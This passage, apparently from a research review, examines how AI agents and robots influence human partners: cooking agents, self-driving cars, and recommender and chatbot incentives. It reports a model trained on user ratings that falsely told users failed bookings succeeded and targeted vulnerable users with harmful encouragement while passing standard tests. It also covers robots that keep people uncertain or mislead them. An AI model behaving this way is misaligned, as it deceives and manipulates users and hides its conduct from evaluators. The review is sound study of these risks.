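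Biswas and colleagues attribute the earlier agents' failures partly to deadlock, since those agents committed first in only 23–46% of games. This is plausible, but they can't test it directly because their analysis excludes every game in which nothing reached the plate. In the remaining games, the NestRL agent's success rate did not differ significantly between games it led and games it followed.

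### Does training in levels prevent private codes?

Training two agents together also exposes each to a partner who adapts, but it tends to produce private conventions, as Hu and colleagues found with the lever game. When Biswas and colleagues tried it in their kitchen, the agents succeeded in 100% of games with their training partners and 18.75% with unfamiliar ones. Some pairs failed even though both agents had learned to make the same salad. For agents trained in levels, success fell by 5 to 28 percentage points with unseen partners. This comparison may overstate the benefit of training in levels, because those agents' unseen partners were followers ready to be led, while the jointly trained agents apparently met partners from other joint training runs.

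Biswas and colleagues also prove a theorem about when training in levels avoids such codes. They define a signalling convention as an arbitrary code that has nothing to do with the task and is incompatible with every other successful way of playing. Their theorem states that no agent at any level will learn one if three assumptions hold:

- the hand-written level-0 policies contain no such codes;
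- each new agent fully maximises its average reward with at least two partners from the level below, and a single policy exists that is a best response to all of them;
- those partners stay fixed while the new agent learns.

The proof works upwards from level 0. An agent that does as well as possible with partners who use no code must be compatible with them. An agent that relies on a signalling convention is compatible only with partners who share it, so the new agent can't be relying on one. The same argument applies to the next level. The lower-level partners don't learn, so they can't develop a new code with the agent.

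The assumption of a single best policy is strong. It fails whenever learning about a partner reduces reward, because an agent that has to probe can't do as well with each partner as an agent made for that partner alone. Training also rarely reaches the exact maximum. The definition covers only codes that fail with everyone else, so an agent could still pick up an odd habit that confuses some partners. The theorem helps explain why frozen partners are useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will understand the resulting agent.

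### Do people follow an agent trained this way?

Twenty-five people recruited online each played ten games with NestRL and ten with PACE, which had trained with its original method. They delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). NestRL's success rate rose over each set of five games, while PACE's stayed about the same. People also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.42 out of 7, compared with 2.56 for PACE).

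These success rates are close to the 82% and 56% that the two agents achieved with simulated followers. The artificial cooks were therefore a reasonable stand-in for people in this game, even though they were built without human data. However, the two agents in the experiment differed in both design and training. When PACE was trained with adaptive cooks, it did about as well as NestRL in simulation, and it might have done so with people too.

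The participants also had little reason to resist the agent's lead. All three salads were worth the same, and people received a bonus for each set of five games in which every salad reached the counter. The study shows that an agent can lead when it and its partner only need to agree on something, but not that people would follow it from a convention they already use to a better one. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robots did get many people to change their plans, but the robots relied on a model of adaptation that the researchers had written by hand.

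### When the partner cannot follow

Taking the lead is riskier if the partner may be unable to follow. Biswas and colleagues used a larger kitchen with six salads and partners who could each make only two of them. NestRL trained with such partners and succeeded in 77% of games with new ones. The older designs succeeded in 28% to 41%, but in this experiment they had trained only with fixed cooks, so the gap could come from the design, the training or both.

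NestRL learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while it watched the other cook. The partner fetched an ingredient of its own after a median of 12 steps if it could use the one NestRL was holding, and after 29 if it couldn't. This delay gave NestRL evidence about what its partner could make before NestRL put anything on the plate, a step it could not undo. NestRL's first pick suited the partner 87% of the time, probably because it could remember earlier games with the same cook.

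NestRL usually failed after picking the wrong ingredient. It changed to a suitable one in 61% of those games, but succeeded in only 21% of the games in which it changed. It never succeeded when it didn't change. A game in this kitchen lasts 80 steps, and by the time a slow reaction had revealed the mistake, there was often too little time left to start again.

The researchers also tested GPT-6.1, which had no training with these partners. It received a written summary of the earlier games and chose from a menu of actions such as picking up or chopping an ingredient. When every partner could make every salad, it simply chose one and succeeded in 89% of games, slightly more than NestRL. With partners who could make only two of the six salads, it succeeded in 33%. Its success rate rose from 16% in the first game of a set to 46% in the fifth, so it did learn something about what its partner could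 do, but much more slowly than the agent that had practised with such partners.

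## How do machines deliberately influence people, and does the effect last?

Much of the research on deliberate influence, in which a machine chooses its actions for their effect on a partner, comes from driving. Two cooks who share a score both gain if one leads the other to a better plan, but each driver has their own destination, and a car that makes room for itself may slow someone else down. People may also meet the same kind of car every day, which gives them time to learn what it is doing.

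### Planning for the driver's best reply

A cautious self-driving car predicts where other cars will go and plans to stay out of their way. In heavy traffic it may never find a gap, because it ignores the possibility that another driver would make room for it. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built other drivers' reactions to the car into its planning.

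They treated the encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The car leads. For each plan u_R that it might carry out over the next few moments, it predicts the driver's best reply:

u_H*(u_R) = the driver's action u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H).

It then chooses the plan that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)). R_H is the driver's reward and R_R is the car's. Suppose a car wants to move into the next lane, just ahead of another driver:

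| Car's plan | Driver's reward for keeping speed | Driver's reward for braking | Predicted reply | Car's reward after that reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in its lane | 10 | 6 | Keep speed | 4 |
| Edge into the next lane | 3 | 6 | Brake | 9 |
| Cut in sharply | −50 | 2 | Brake | 5 |

The car should edge in, because the driver's best reply is to brake. But if the car loses 20 points when the driver keeps going, edging in is better than staying put only if the driver brakes at least 83% of the time.

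In a full game, the driver would also try to influence the car. Sadigh (2017) explains in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* that this game takes too long to solve and that people don't solve such games in everyday life. The simpler version assumes that the driver can foresee the car's plan over a short period and responds as well as possible. To estimate the driver's reward, the researchers recorded driving in a simulator and applied inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward that would explain the behaviour.

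Steering and speed vary continuously, so the car can't compare every plan in a table. It improves a plan in small steps, guided by how its total reward would change:

∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (∂u_H*/∂u_R).

The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan, and the second is the indirect effect through the driver's response. A planner that treats other cars as moving obstacles ignores the second term. The car carries out only the first step of the best plan it finds, then plans again.

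Ten people drove alongside this car in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. For each situation, the researchers added a term to the car's reward for the effect they wanted, such as slowing the driver down. The car produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. It pulled in front of people to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. All three manoeuvres had a significant effect in the intended direction, although the drivers did not respond exactly as the model predicted. Sadigh warns that the model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios".

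Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes this work as influencing people "toward safer outcomes", but the experiment tested whether drivers did what the added term rewarded, not whether outcomes were safer. The method works the same way whether the car slows a driver to prevent an accident or to reach its own destination sooner.

### Learning how a partner's strategy changes

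A driver who has encountered the car before may respond differently the next time. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) imagine a self-driving car that brakes for no apparent reason. The driver behind it slows down the first time and goes around it the next. Their method, LILI, learns to predict such changes without first estimating the driver's reward.

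Like LIAM, LILI uses two neural networks to summarise the partner's strategy as a short list of numbers, z. In LILI, z stays the same during an encounter but can change before the next one, so the agent learns to predict the next z from its record of the latest encounter. The agent's policy also receives z, and learns to maximise

Σᵢ γⁱ × E[total reward in encounter i],

where γ makes later encounters count for less. The agent gets no separate reward for influence. It learns to influence its partner because the way it ends one encounter can affect how much it earns in the next.

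In one simulation, the agent chases a hidden target around a circle. The target moves clockwise if the agent finished the last round inside the circle and anticlockwise if it finished outside. A version of LILI that considered only the current round went straight to the target each time. The full version deliberately stopped short of the target or overshot it, which kept the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point.

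Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the other robot had last blocked. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for a standard learning method that did not model the striker's strategy. The researchers then gave a bonus for blocks on the left, and LILI got the striker to shoot left 41% of the time. The maximum possible was 50%, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row. Against the version without influence, the striker shot left, middle and right equally often.

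This influence did not carry over to people, because LILI had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when a person's shots were less precise. Xie and colleagues instead tested the version without influence against one expert, who used the same rule as the robot striker. It blocked 29 of 40 shots, while the standard method blocked 18. This suggests that the robot could anticipate a person who followed a known rule, but not that it could influence anyone.

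Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on recordings of people. In this method, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards instead of experimenting on live partners. Its training also discourages it from overestimating the value of actions that rarely appear in the recordings.

The agent can combine pieces of different games into a strategy that nobody in the recordings used. In one Overcooked game, a player picks up a plate by mistake and leaves it on a counter. In another, a player notices a plate nearby and picks it up to serve the soup. The agent can learn from such pieces that leaving a plate beside its partner may get the partner to serve. In a kitchen where the team earned double if the person delivered the soup, the agent put a plate near the person, who dropped an onion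 and served the soup. The researchers checked that this strategy did not appear in the training data.

A second agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from recent moves. The team earned double for tomato-only soups, so when the partner seemed to be heading for the onions, the agent blocked the way. Once the partner turned towards the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work.

Ten people played with these agents and several alternatives. In both experiments, the researchers' agent scored higher than the alternatives, including Fictitious Co-Play in the first. To test whether the second agent was simply better at cooking, the researchers paired each agent with a scripted partner that always used onions. All the agents scored about the same with this partner, which is good evidence that the second agent's advantage with people came from changing how those people played.

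Hong and colleagues also point out that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because every game begins with empty pots and the first soup takes time to make. They describe the second agent's effect as long-term, but each game lasted only 400 steps. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone would still avoid the onions the next day, or after working out why the agent kept getting in the way.

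### What counts as influence, and how quickly it fades

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, give a formal definition. Suppose a robot starts with one policy and a person with another. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

- the robot's expected total reward is higher than with its original policy;
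- the person follows a different policy when interacting with it.

Whether the person benefits doesn't matter under this definition. In the lane-changing example, edging in can count as influence although it lowers the driver's reward from 10 to 6 while raising the car's from 4 to 9. Passing a plate to a partner can also count, although both the robot and the partner gain. The definition excludes showing someone a faster way to work if the robot earns nothing from it.

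"Policy" is also slightly ambiguous here. A driver who brakes for a car that cuts in has not necessarily changed policy, but Sagheb and colleagues treat a switch from aggressive to defensive driving as a change of policy, even if the driver is reacting to a single manoeuvre.

Their first study tested whether Stackelberg influence lasts. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) had already reported it in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Forty-five people took part online and ten in person. Each met a self-driving car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car planned each encounter as a new game, on the assumption that the driver would always choose the best reply.

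Online participants watched a short animation and chose whether to yield or pass. They passed significantly more often in their last encounter than in their first, both overall and in the highway and intersection settings considered separately. The change at the roundabout was not significant (p = 0.248). People rarely yielded there from the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car had little influence there to begin with. In-person participants drove with a wheel and pedals, and in all three settings they got significantly further along the road in their last encounter than in their first.

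The in-person drivers had practised without the other car until they reached expert scores, so general improvement at the game is a less likely explanation. But the study had no comparison group that drove with a car not programmed to influence them, so some of the change could come from getting used to sharing the road with any other car.

The incentives also matter. The researchers rewarded the car for slowing people down and gave people points for making progress, so drivers who wanted a good score had a reason to learn how to get past it. In Biswas and colleagues' salad kitchen, where both cooks earned the same reward, people did better with the leading agent as they got to know it. The driving study shows that people learn to resist a machine that works against them, but they may not learn to resist one that helps.

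### Planning for people who adapt

If drivers learn from each encounter, the car needs to consider how today's merge will affect their response tomorrow. Sagheb and colleagues model this as a MOMDP, in which the positions of the cars are visible and two things about the driver are hidden. One is the driver's current strategy, z, such as driving defensively. The other, φ, is the rule by which the driver changes strategy, such as "slow down if that car merges". The model has three parts:

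- the driver's action depends on the traffic and on z;
- the next z depends on the current z, what both cars just did and φ;
- the next φ depends on the current φ and what both cars just did.

If the car merges once, z may change from aggressive to defensive. If it merges repeatedly, φ may change, so that the driver speeds up on seeing the car instead. The car uses the driver's actions to update its belief about z and φ, and considers their effect on its total reward when it plans.

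Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier methods are simplified versions of this model. The Stackelberg car leaves out φ and assumes the driver responds to its planned actions. LILI lets z change between encounters but assumes the rule behind the changes stays the same, and it acts on a single estimate of z instead of a full belief.

One of their simulated drivers became more aggressive if the car had merged in front of it in more than three of the last six encounters. Suppose the rewards are those in the lane-changing table, and this driver brakes for the car only while defensive. If the car merges every time, the driver stops cooperating after four encounters, but if it merges every other time, the driver keeps cooperating because the car merges in only three of any six encounters. Over 30 encounters, merging every other time earns the car 15 × 9 + 15 × 4 = 195 points, compared with 120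 if it never merges. The car therefore does best in the long term by using its influence less often than it could.

In simulation, the car with the full model slowed these drivers more than the Stackelberg car did, and had fewer collisions over 100 encounters. The test favoured the full model, which already included the two roles the simulated driver switched between.

### Keeping people uncertain

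Solving the full model is slow, since the car has to consider every way in which its belief might change. Sagheb and colleagues therefore derived an approximation, One-Step, which looks only one belief update ahead. In this version, φ is the person's belief about what the robot wants. The robot maximises

(its usual total reward) + λ × H(φ),

where H is the entropy of that belief after the next step and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. Higher entropy means more uncertainty, so the robot gains by keeping people unsure of its aims. If someone is sure that a drone will always give way, they can walk straight ahead. If they think there is an even chance that it won't, they may wait.

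In their 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues tried several ways to make a robot less predictable. One added random noise to its movements, another rewarded it for visiting new positions, and a third rewarded uncertainty about its aims. The third was better at slowing all five kinds of simulated driver than noise or the ordinary Stackelberg method. They write that a robot may "mislead" people to maintain its influence.

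They tested this third method with a real drone. Eleven people (ten men, average age 22) walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while the drone flew across their path. If a person insisted on going first, the drone backed up. Each person crossed paths 25 times with a Stackelberg drone, which always gave way at the same distance, and 25 times with a drone that switched randomly between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up (p < 0.001).

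That result is hard to interpret because time in reverse measures what the drone did, and a drone that sometimes waits until a person is very close may reverse less even if people walk exactly as before. The test also treated hundreds of crossings from only 11 people as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. With the Stackelberg drone, people seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to it, but the increase in reversing time was not significant (p = 0.09). The drone study therefore doesn't confirm that influence fades and is only modest evidence that unpredictability preserves it. The 2025 paper presents the same experiment as a test of One-Step.

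Its new experiment is stronger. Twenty college-age participants, 16 of them men, drove in a simulator with three versions of a self-driving car. One version used the Stackelberg method, another used the same method with random noise added, and the third used a close approximation to the full model. Each participant met each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for a total of 180 trials per person.

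All three cars slowed people or got them to yield at first. By the end, people had found ways around the Stackelberg and noisy cars, but the car with the full model still held them back. On average, they made significantly less progress with it in both settings. It also had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, though no fewer than the noisy car on the highway.

People rated the car with the full model as significantly less predictable than either alternative, and felt they had to change their driving more. The noisy car's failure suggests that random variation is not enough for a car to keep its influence. The car had to be hard to anticipate in ways that affected what the driver should do.

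Some of its success may have been obstruction. A car can stop someone from getting ahead by staying in front of them, whether or not they change their strategy, so measuring progress along the road doesn't distinguish obstruction from influence. Participants' ratings indicated that they thought they had changed how they drove, which is some evidence of influence, though only self-reported.

The experiments are also limited evidence about ordinary traffic. The samples were small, mostly male and mostly from one university. Nobody in the simulator could get hurt, so people may have taken risks they would avoid on a road, or found it easier to resist the car. As in the first study, the car's reward rose when people slowed down, while their scores rose when they made progress. "Long-term" here means many repetitions in a single stretch of driving. Each new trial began as soon as the last one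 ended, so even over 60 encounters with one car, people had no days or weeks to talk to other drivers or reconsider. The results also can't show whether it is acceptable for a car to conceal its aims from the people around it.

### Making intentions easier to read

Robot designers usually want to reduce people's uncertainty about what a robot will do. In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa described legible motion, which lets an observer quickly work out the robot's goal. Legible motion also influences people, because someone who knows what a robot is about to do can plan around it.

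In the hindsight-optimisation example, a robot arm is in front of two bottles. If the arm moves straight ahead, an observer learns nothing about which bottle is its goal. After a move to the right, the remaining cost is 4 if the goal is the right-hand bottle and 6 if it is the left-hand one. An observer who uses the inverse-planning formula, with β at 1, would go from 50% to 88% confidence that the goal is the right-hand bottle. The entropy of the observer's belief would fall from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. The arm could make its goal even clearer by swinging further to the right than it needs to, although that would take longer.

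One-Step gives a bonus for high entropy, so it would favour moving straight ahead. Putting a minus sign in front of λ would make the same formula favour the clearer movement. But low entropy alone doesn't make a robot legible, because the person has to be confident about the right goal.

When both partners want the same result, legible motion gives the person information and leaves the choice to them. A person who sees early which bottle the robot is reaching for can take the other or move their hand out of the way. The NestRL cook led similarly when it picked up an ingredient and its partner fetched another for the same salad. When interests conflict, the person can use the information against the robot, as drivers do when they refuse to let a hesitant car merge.

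Mun and colleagues designed BAIT for this second situation. They argue that the unpredictability of the earlier methods narrows safety margins and makes people trust the robot less. BAIT builds on the 2025 model but plans with a cost that has two parts:

w × (cost of losing influence) + (1 − w) × (cost of losing trust).

The first part of the cost is high when the driver sees the car as easy to exploit, and the second discourages erratic behaviour. The designer chooses w, from 0 for trust alone to 1 for influence alone. The cost applies only when the cars are close enough to be negotiating for space. A separate constraint protects the car's performance on its task.

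In a study with human participants, BAIT merged about as well as methods that rely on unpredictability, and people trusted it significantly more. Methods that optimised only for trust performed worse at the task. This suggests that a car can be assertive without being erratic, and that much of the uncertainty in the earlier experiments may have been unnecessary. Mun and colleagues also tested BAIT on real vehicles. It merged in ten successive encounters, and the human driver kept yielding. This was a short test, since drivers in the first study had 12 encounters in each setting to adapt to the car.

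## What can go wrong when a machine shapes its partner's behaviour?

The driving experiments showed that a car can often change what people do, but they did not show that people were right to change. When a machine is wrong, it can lead its partner to act on its mistakes. Training can even reward a machine for changing what its partner wants, although nobody designed it to do so. People who get used to a machine's help may also stop checking what it does.

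### When the machine is wrong about the better option

In the bottle experiment, the robot knew which bottle was worth more because the researchers had set the values. A robot in a real kitchen has to estimate such things, for instance by judging from a camera image how well it can grip each bottle. Suppose that getting the person to switch gains 1 point if the robot is right about the better bottle and loses 1 if it is wrong. Friction with someone who takes two steps on average to give way costs another 0.64 points, at the penalty that Nikolaidis and colleagues chose. If *p* is the probability that the robot is right, insisting earns an average of

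*p* − (1 − *p*) − 0.64 = 2*p* − 1.64.

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.82, so a robot that is 75% sure should give way even though it is probably right. If a mistake loses *L* points instead of 1, the threshold becomes (*L* + 0.64) / (*L* + 1). Dropping a wine glass in the trust experiment lost 9 points, and with that loss the robot would have to be more than 96% sure.

The person's disagreement is also evidence. Suppose the robot picks the better of two bottles 90% of the time, the person does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The robot is right and the person wrong in 18% of cases, and the person is right and the robot wrong in 8%. When they disagree, then, the robot is right only 69% of the time, too low to justify insisting on its choice. To justify insisting with this partner, it would have to be right about 95% of the time overall.

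Designers can't rely on the person to catch a robot's mistakes, since many people in the bottle experiment followed the robot without knowing why. As a safeguard, the machine can give its reason, such as a weak grip on the left bottle, so that the person can check it. But Mirsky and colleagues report that explanations do not consistently improve how well people and AI perform together. People can accept a fluent explanation even if it doesn't reveal what the recommendation depends on. Designers can also measure how often the machine is right when people disagree with it, and use that figure instead of its general accuracy. This requires an independent way to judge who was right.

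### How a reward can create an incentive to change people

A machine can also cause trouble without making mistakes about the task. If its reward depends on how people react, it may earn more by changing the people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish an incentive to do this from an intent. An incentive exists if the behaviour would increase the system's reward in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a path runs from the machine's action through some feature of the person to the reward, the machine has an incentive to control that feature. In the bottle task, the arm's movement can change the person's goal, which determines the penalty for disagreement, so the robot has an incentive to change the goal.

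A system with an incentive to manipulate people may never act on it. A video recommender that earns reward for viewing time could gain by luring people into a long series that they feel unable to abandon, but it might not learn to do this if it has too little data or training. Conversely, a language model can copy manipulative phrases from internet text even though nothing rewards it for doing so.

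A system has intent, in their sense, only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This doesn't imply that the system is conscious, and its designers remain responsible. The bottle robot qualifies because it calculates how moving right might change the person's mind. Intent is much harder to establish in a neural network. One suggested test is to alter how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adjusts to preserve its influence.

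### Whose preferences should count?

The assistance games described earlier assume that the person's wishes are hidden but fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the second assumption. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, contains the usual states *s* and actions *a*, plus a set of possible cognitive states θ for the person. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule

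T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state together. The machine's action can therefore change both what happens and how the person will judge it.

In the main example, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing him the theories makes him believe them, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state.

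| Bob's state | Reward for leaving him alone | Reward for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system counts each step as Bob judges it at the time. The first conspiracy theory loses 100 points, because Bob does not yet want it, but every later one earns 100. Over two steps, showing them totals 0 points and leaving Bob alone totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Over five steps, the answer depends on which Bob does the judging:

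| Preferences used to judge all five steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 50 | 300 |
| Bob's at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Bob's at the end | 50 | 500 |

If the system tried to solve this problem by using the preferences Bob started with, and he was already a believer, it would work to keep him one and ignore any later change of mind. Relying on initial preferences can also make people miserable. In another example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he will hate the life once he has it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

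Hypothetical preferences also have problems. A designer could use the preferences Bob would have developed without the machine, but then a tutor or therapy program would get no credit for helping someone want something better. The designer could instead use those of a wiser or better-informed Bob, but somebody would have to decide what they are. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in some settings. Their own most careful rule permits only behaviour that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction, which in Bob's case means leaving him alone.

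The numbers in the first table can also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes at first but welcomes once she has some energy. Many people would approve of the nudge but object to converting Bob. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, any formula that uses only these numbers gives the same result for both.

The same problem can arise in teamwork, as a version of Overcooked shows. The person cares about the score and at first enjoys only delivering soups, but each onion they put in a pot moves their taste halfway towards onions. A soup takes three onions and one delivery, so somebody who loves onions can get 3 points of enjoyment per soup, and somebody who loves deliveries only 1. A robot that maximises the person's enjoyment at each moment therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the person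 takes up onions. A robot that optimises for the person's original taste has an incentive to keep them away from onions instead. Hong and colleagues' cooking agent also got in people's way, in its case to raise the team's score, so someone who sees a robot block a person may not be able to tell which of these aims it has.

Designers can try to remove the incentive by limiting what the machine can do or by penalising influence. They can also have the machine plan as if its actions had no effect on certain parts of the person's state, such as their moods. A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, but it can make clickbait more attractive, because the system no longer counts the trust it will lose later. Both papers support these safeguards mainly with theory and small examples. A robot that avoids all influence also can't lead its partner to a better plan.

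### Assistants that learn to please

Training chatbots on people's ratings, as RLHF does, resembles judging Bob by his preferences at the end, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. To test where this could lead, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model is small by current standards and had already had safety training.

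Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted approval. This happened even when only 2% of simulated users would reward such replies. The model identified these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else, so standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the problem.

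Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data as a safeguard did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm, but not reliably. With this filtering, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

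When the model could write out its reasoning privately, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. These justifications may not be evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The experiments used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated ratings were not always realistic. The experiments show that the incentive to earn good ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it does so in products.

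Later work with real people shows milder forms of the same problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. In a live study, a sycophantic AI raised people's ratings of how far they were in the right by 1.06 points and lowered their stated likelihood of repairing the relationship by 0.51. It also raised their stated likelihood of returning to the AI by 0.51 points and their trust in its performance by 0.30. These estimates adjust for attitudes to AI, personality and demographics. People rated the AI more favourably even though it made them less willing to make amends, which is a reason to be wary of using their ratings as the reward. The results for repairing the relationship and returning to the AI measure stated intentions rather than actual behaviour.

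In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They asked whether a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. An automated system rated the conversations so that researchers did not have to read them. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

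Some users repeatedly asked for word-for-word romantic messages and apparently sent them as written. A few later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But most of the figures are for potential harm, because a chat rarely shows what the person did next. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

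Conversations with moderate or severe potential again received higher approval ratings than average, despite the risk. A reward model trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. People may simply like handing over some decisions, and deferring to an assistant is not a loss of control if the result still fits what they value.

### Warning people while it happens

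If training cannot reliably prevent manipulation, an interface might help people notice it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to push people towards a harmful aim without revealing it. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky investments.

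About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a compulsory warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each suspect reply had a label below it for emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

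Everyone rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without warnings and 3.3 points with them, a 78% smaller shift (d = 0.50, where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations). The 15.3 points are an imperfect measure of the chatbot's influence, because the study didn't compare it with an honest chatbot. The system also offered topics on which people had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. This rise should have affected both groups similarly, so the difference between them is much better evidence.

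The warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but lowered their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. Even with warnings, 40.5% of people's messages showed no resistance, and fewer than one in 20 challenged the chatbot's motives.

This interface isn't ready to protect people from an unknown chatbot. The chatbot planned its tactic before each reply, and the interface displayed that plan rather than detecting manipulation itself. When Smith and colleagues tried to have a language model identify the tactics from the text, its labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. Nobody tested the warnings on an honest assistant, so they might also put people off good advice. The study lasted one session, and because it tested all the features together, a single notice might have worked as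 well.

### Relying too much and feeling less in control

A machine with no hidden aim can still weaken its partner's judgement. Mirsky and colleagues argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. Suppose a robot chooses correctly between two options in 80 of 100 cases. A person who always accepts its choice also gets 80 right. A person who accepts 70 of the correct choices and only 5 of the 20 wrong ones accepts less often but gets 85 right.

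Some evidence suggests that people fall short of this. According to Mirsky and colleagues, people may rely on a chatbot's errors when it states them confidently. Longer-term studies have also linked heavier voluntary chatbot use with greater dependence. This does not show that the chatbots caused the dependence, since people already inclined to depend on one may use it more.

The sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences, is a separate matter. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of agency and autonomy in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*. Some used questionnaires, while others asked people to judge the time between an action and its effect, which tends to seem shorter when the action is voluntary.

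In two experiments, people had a weaker sense of agency when they did a task with a robot than when they did it alone, though this comparison can't show whether a human partner would have had the same effect. Industrial robots were associated with less autonomy for workers in repetitive jobs but more for those whose work was social or done on computers. The review found no consistent direction for any of the factors it examined. The studies differed too much to combine statistically, and the review did not formally assess their quality.

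In one experiment, people near a delivery robot felt more in control when it displayed the path it was going to take, and less in control when it displayed the path it expected them to take. They felt pressure to follow the path predicted for them, although nobody had told them to. This supports making a robot's own plans easy to read, and suggests that showing people a prediction of their behaviour can push them towards it.

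Help on request may be another safeguard. In a survey of people who had worked alongside robots, those who received help as needed reported more autonomy than those who received constant help or none, but younger respondents felt most autonomous with no help. Trust-aware planning could reduce unearned trust, but the deliberate failures that Chen and colleagues proposed for this have not been tested with people.

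The review excluded robots that need a human operator, so it is only indirect evidence about shared autonomy. Genua and colleagues' comparison of controllers showed that the feeling of control in shared autonomy can also be a poor guide to who is doing the work.

Claims about lasting harm are mostly conjecture so far. In interviews about care and companion robots, people said too much help could lead to mental or physical decline, but Glawe and colleagues found that most research used short laboratory tasks. To test for such decline, researchers would have to take the help away after weeks or months and measure how well people manage without it.

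## When is it acceptable to guide a partner, and when is it manipulation?

A robot cook that starts a better salad and a chatbot that talks somebody into a risky investment both change what a person does. Sagheb and colleagues' definition of influence can fit both, because it requires only that the machine gets more reward and the person's policy changes. Whether the influence is acceptable depends on how it works, whom it serves and whether the person could have refused.

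### Persuasion, coercion, nudges and manipulation

Suppose a person steers a robot arm towards the bottle on the left, while the robot's software rates the bottle on the right as better. A designer could have the robot try to change the person's mind in several ways:

- Rational persuasion gives the person a reason. The screen might show, truthfully, that the gripper would have a weak hold on the left bottle.
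- Coercion leaves the person only one acceptable choice. The arm might stop working until they choose the bottle on the right.
- A nudge makes one option easier or more noticeable without removing the others. The screen might highlight the bottle on the right.
- Manipulation is the hardest to define, but a clear example would be a robot that pretends to struggle with the left bottle.

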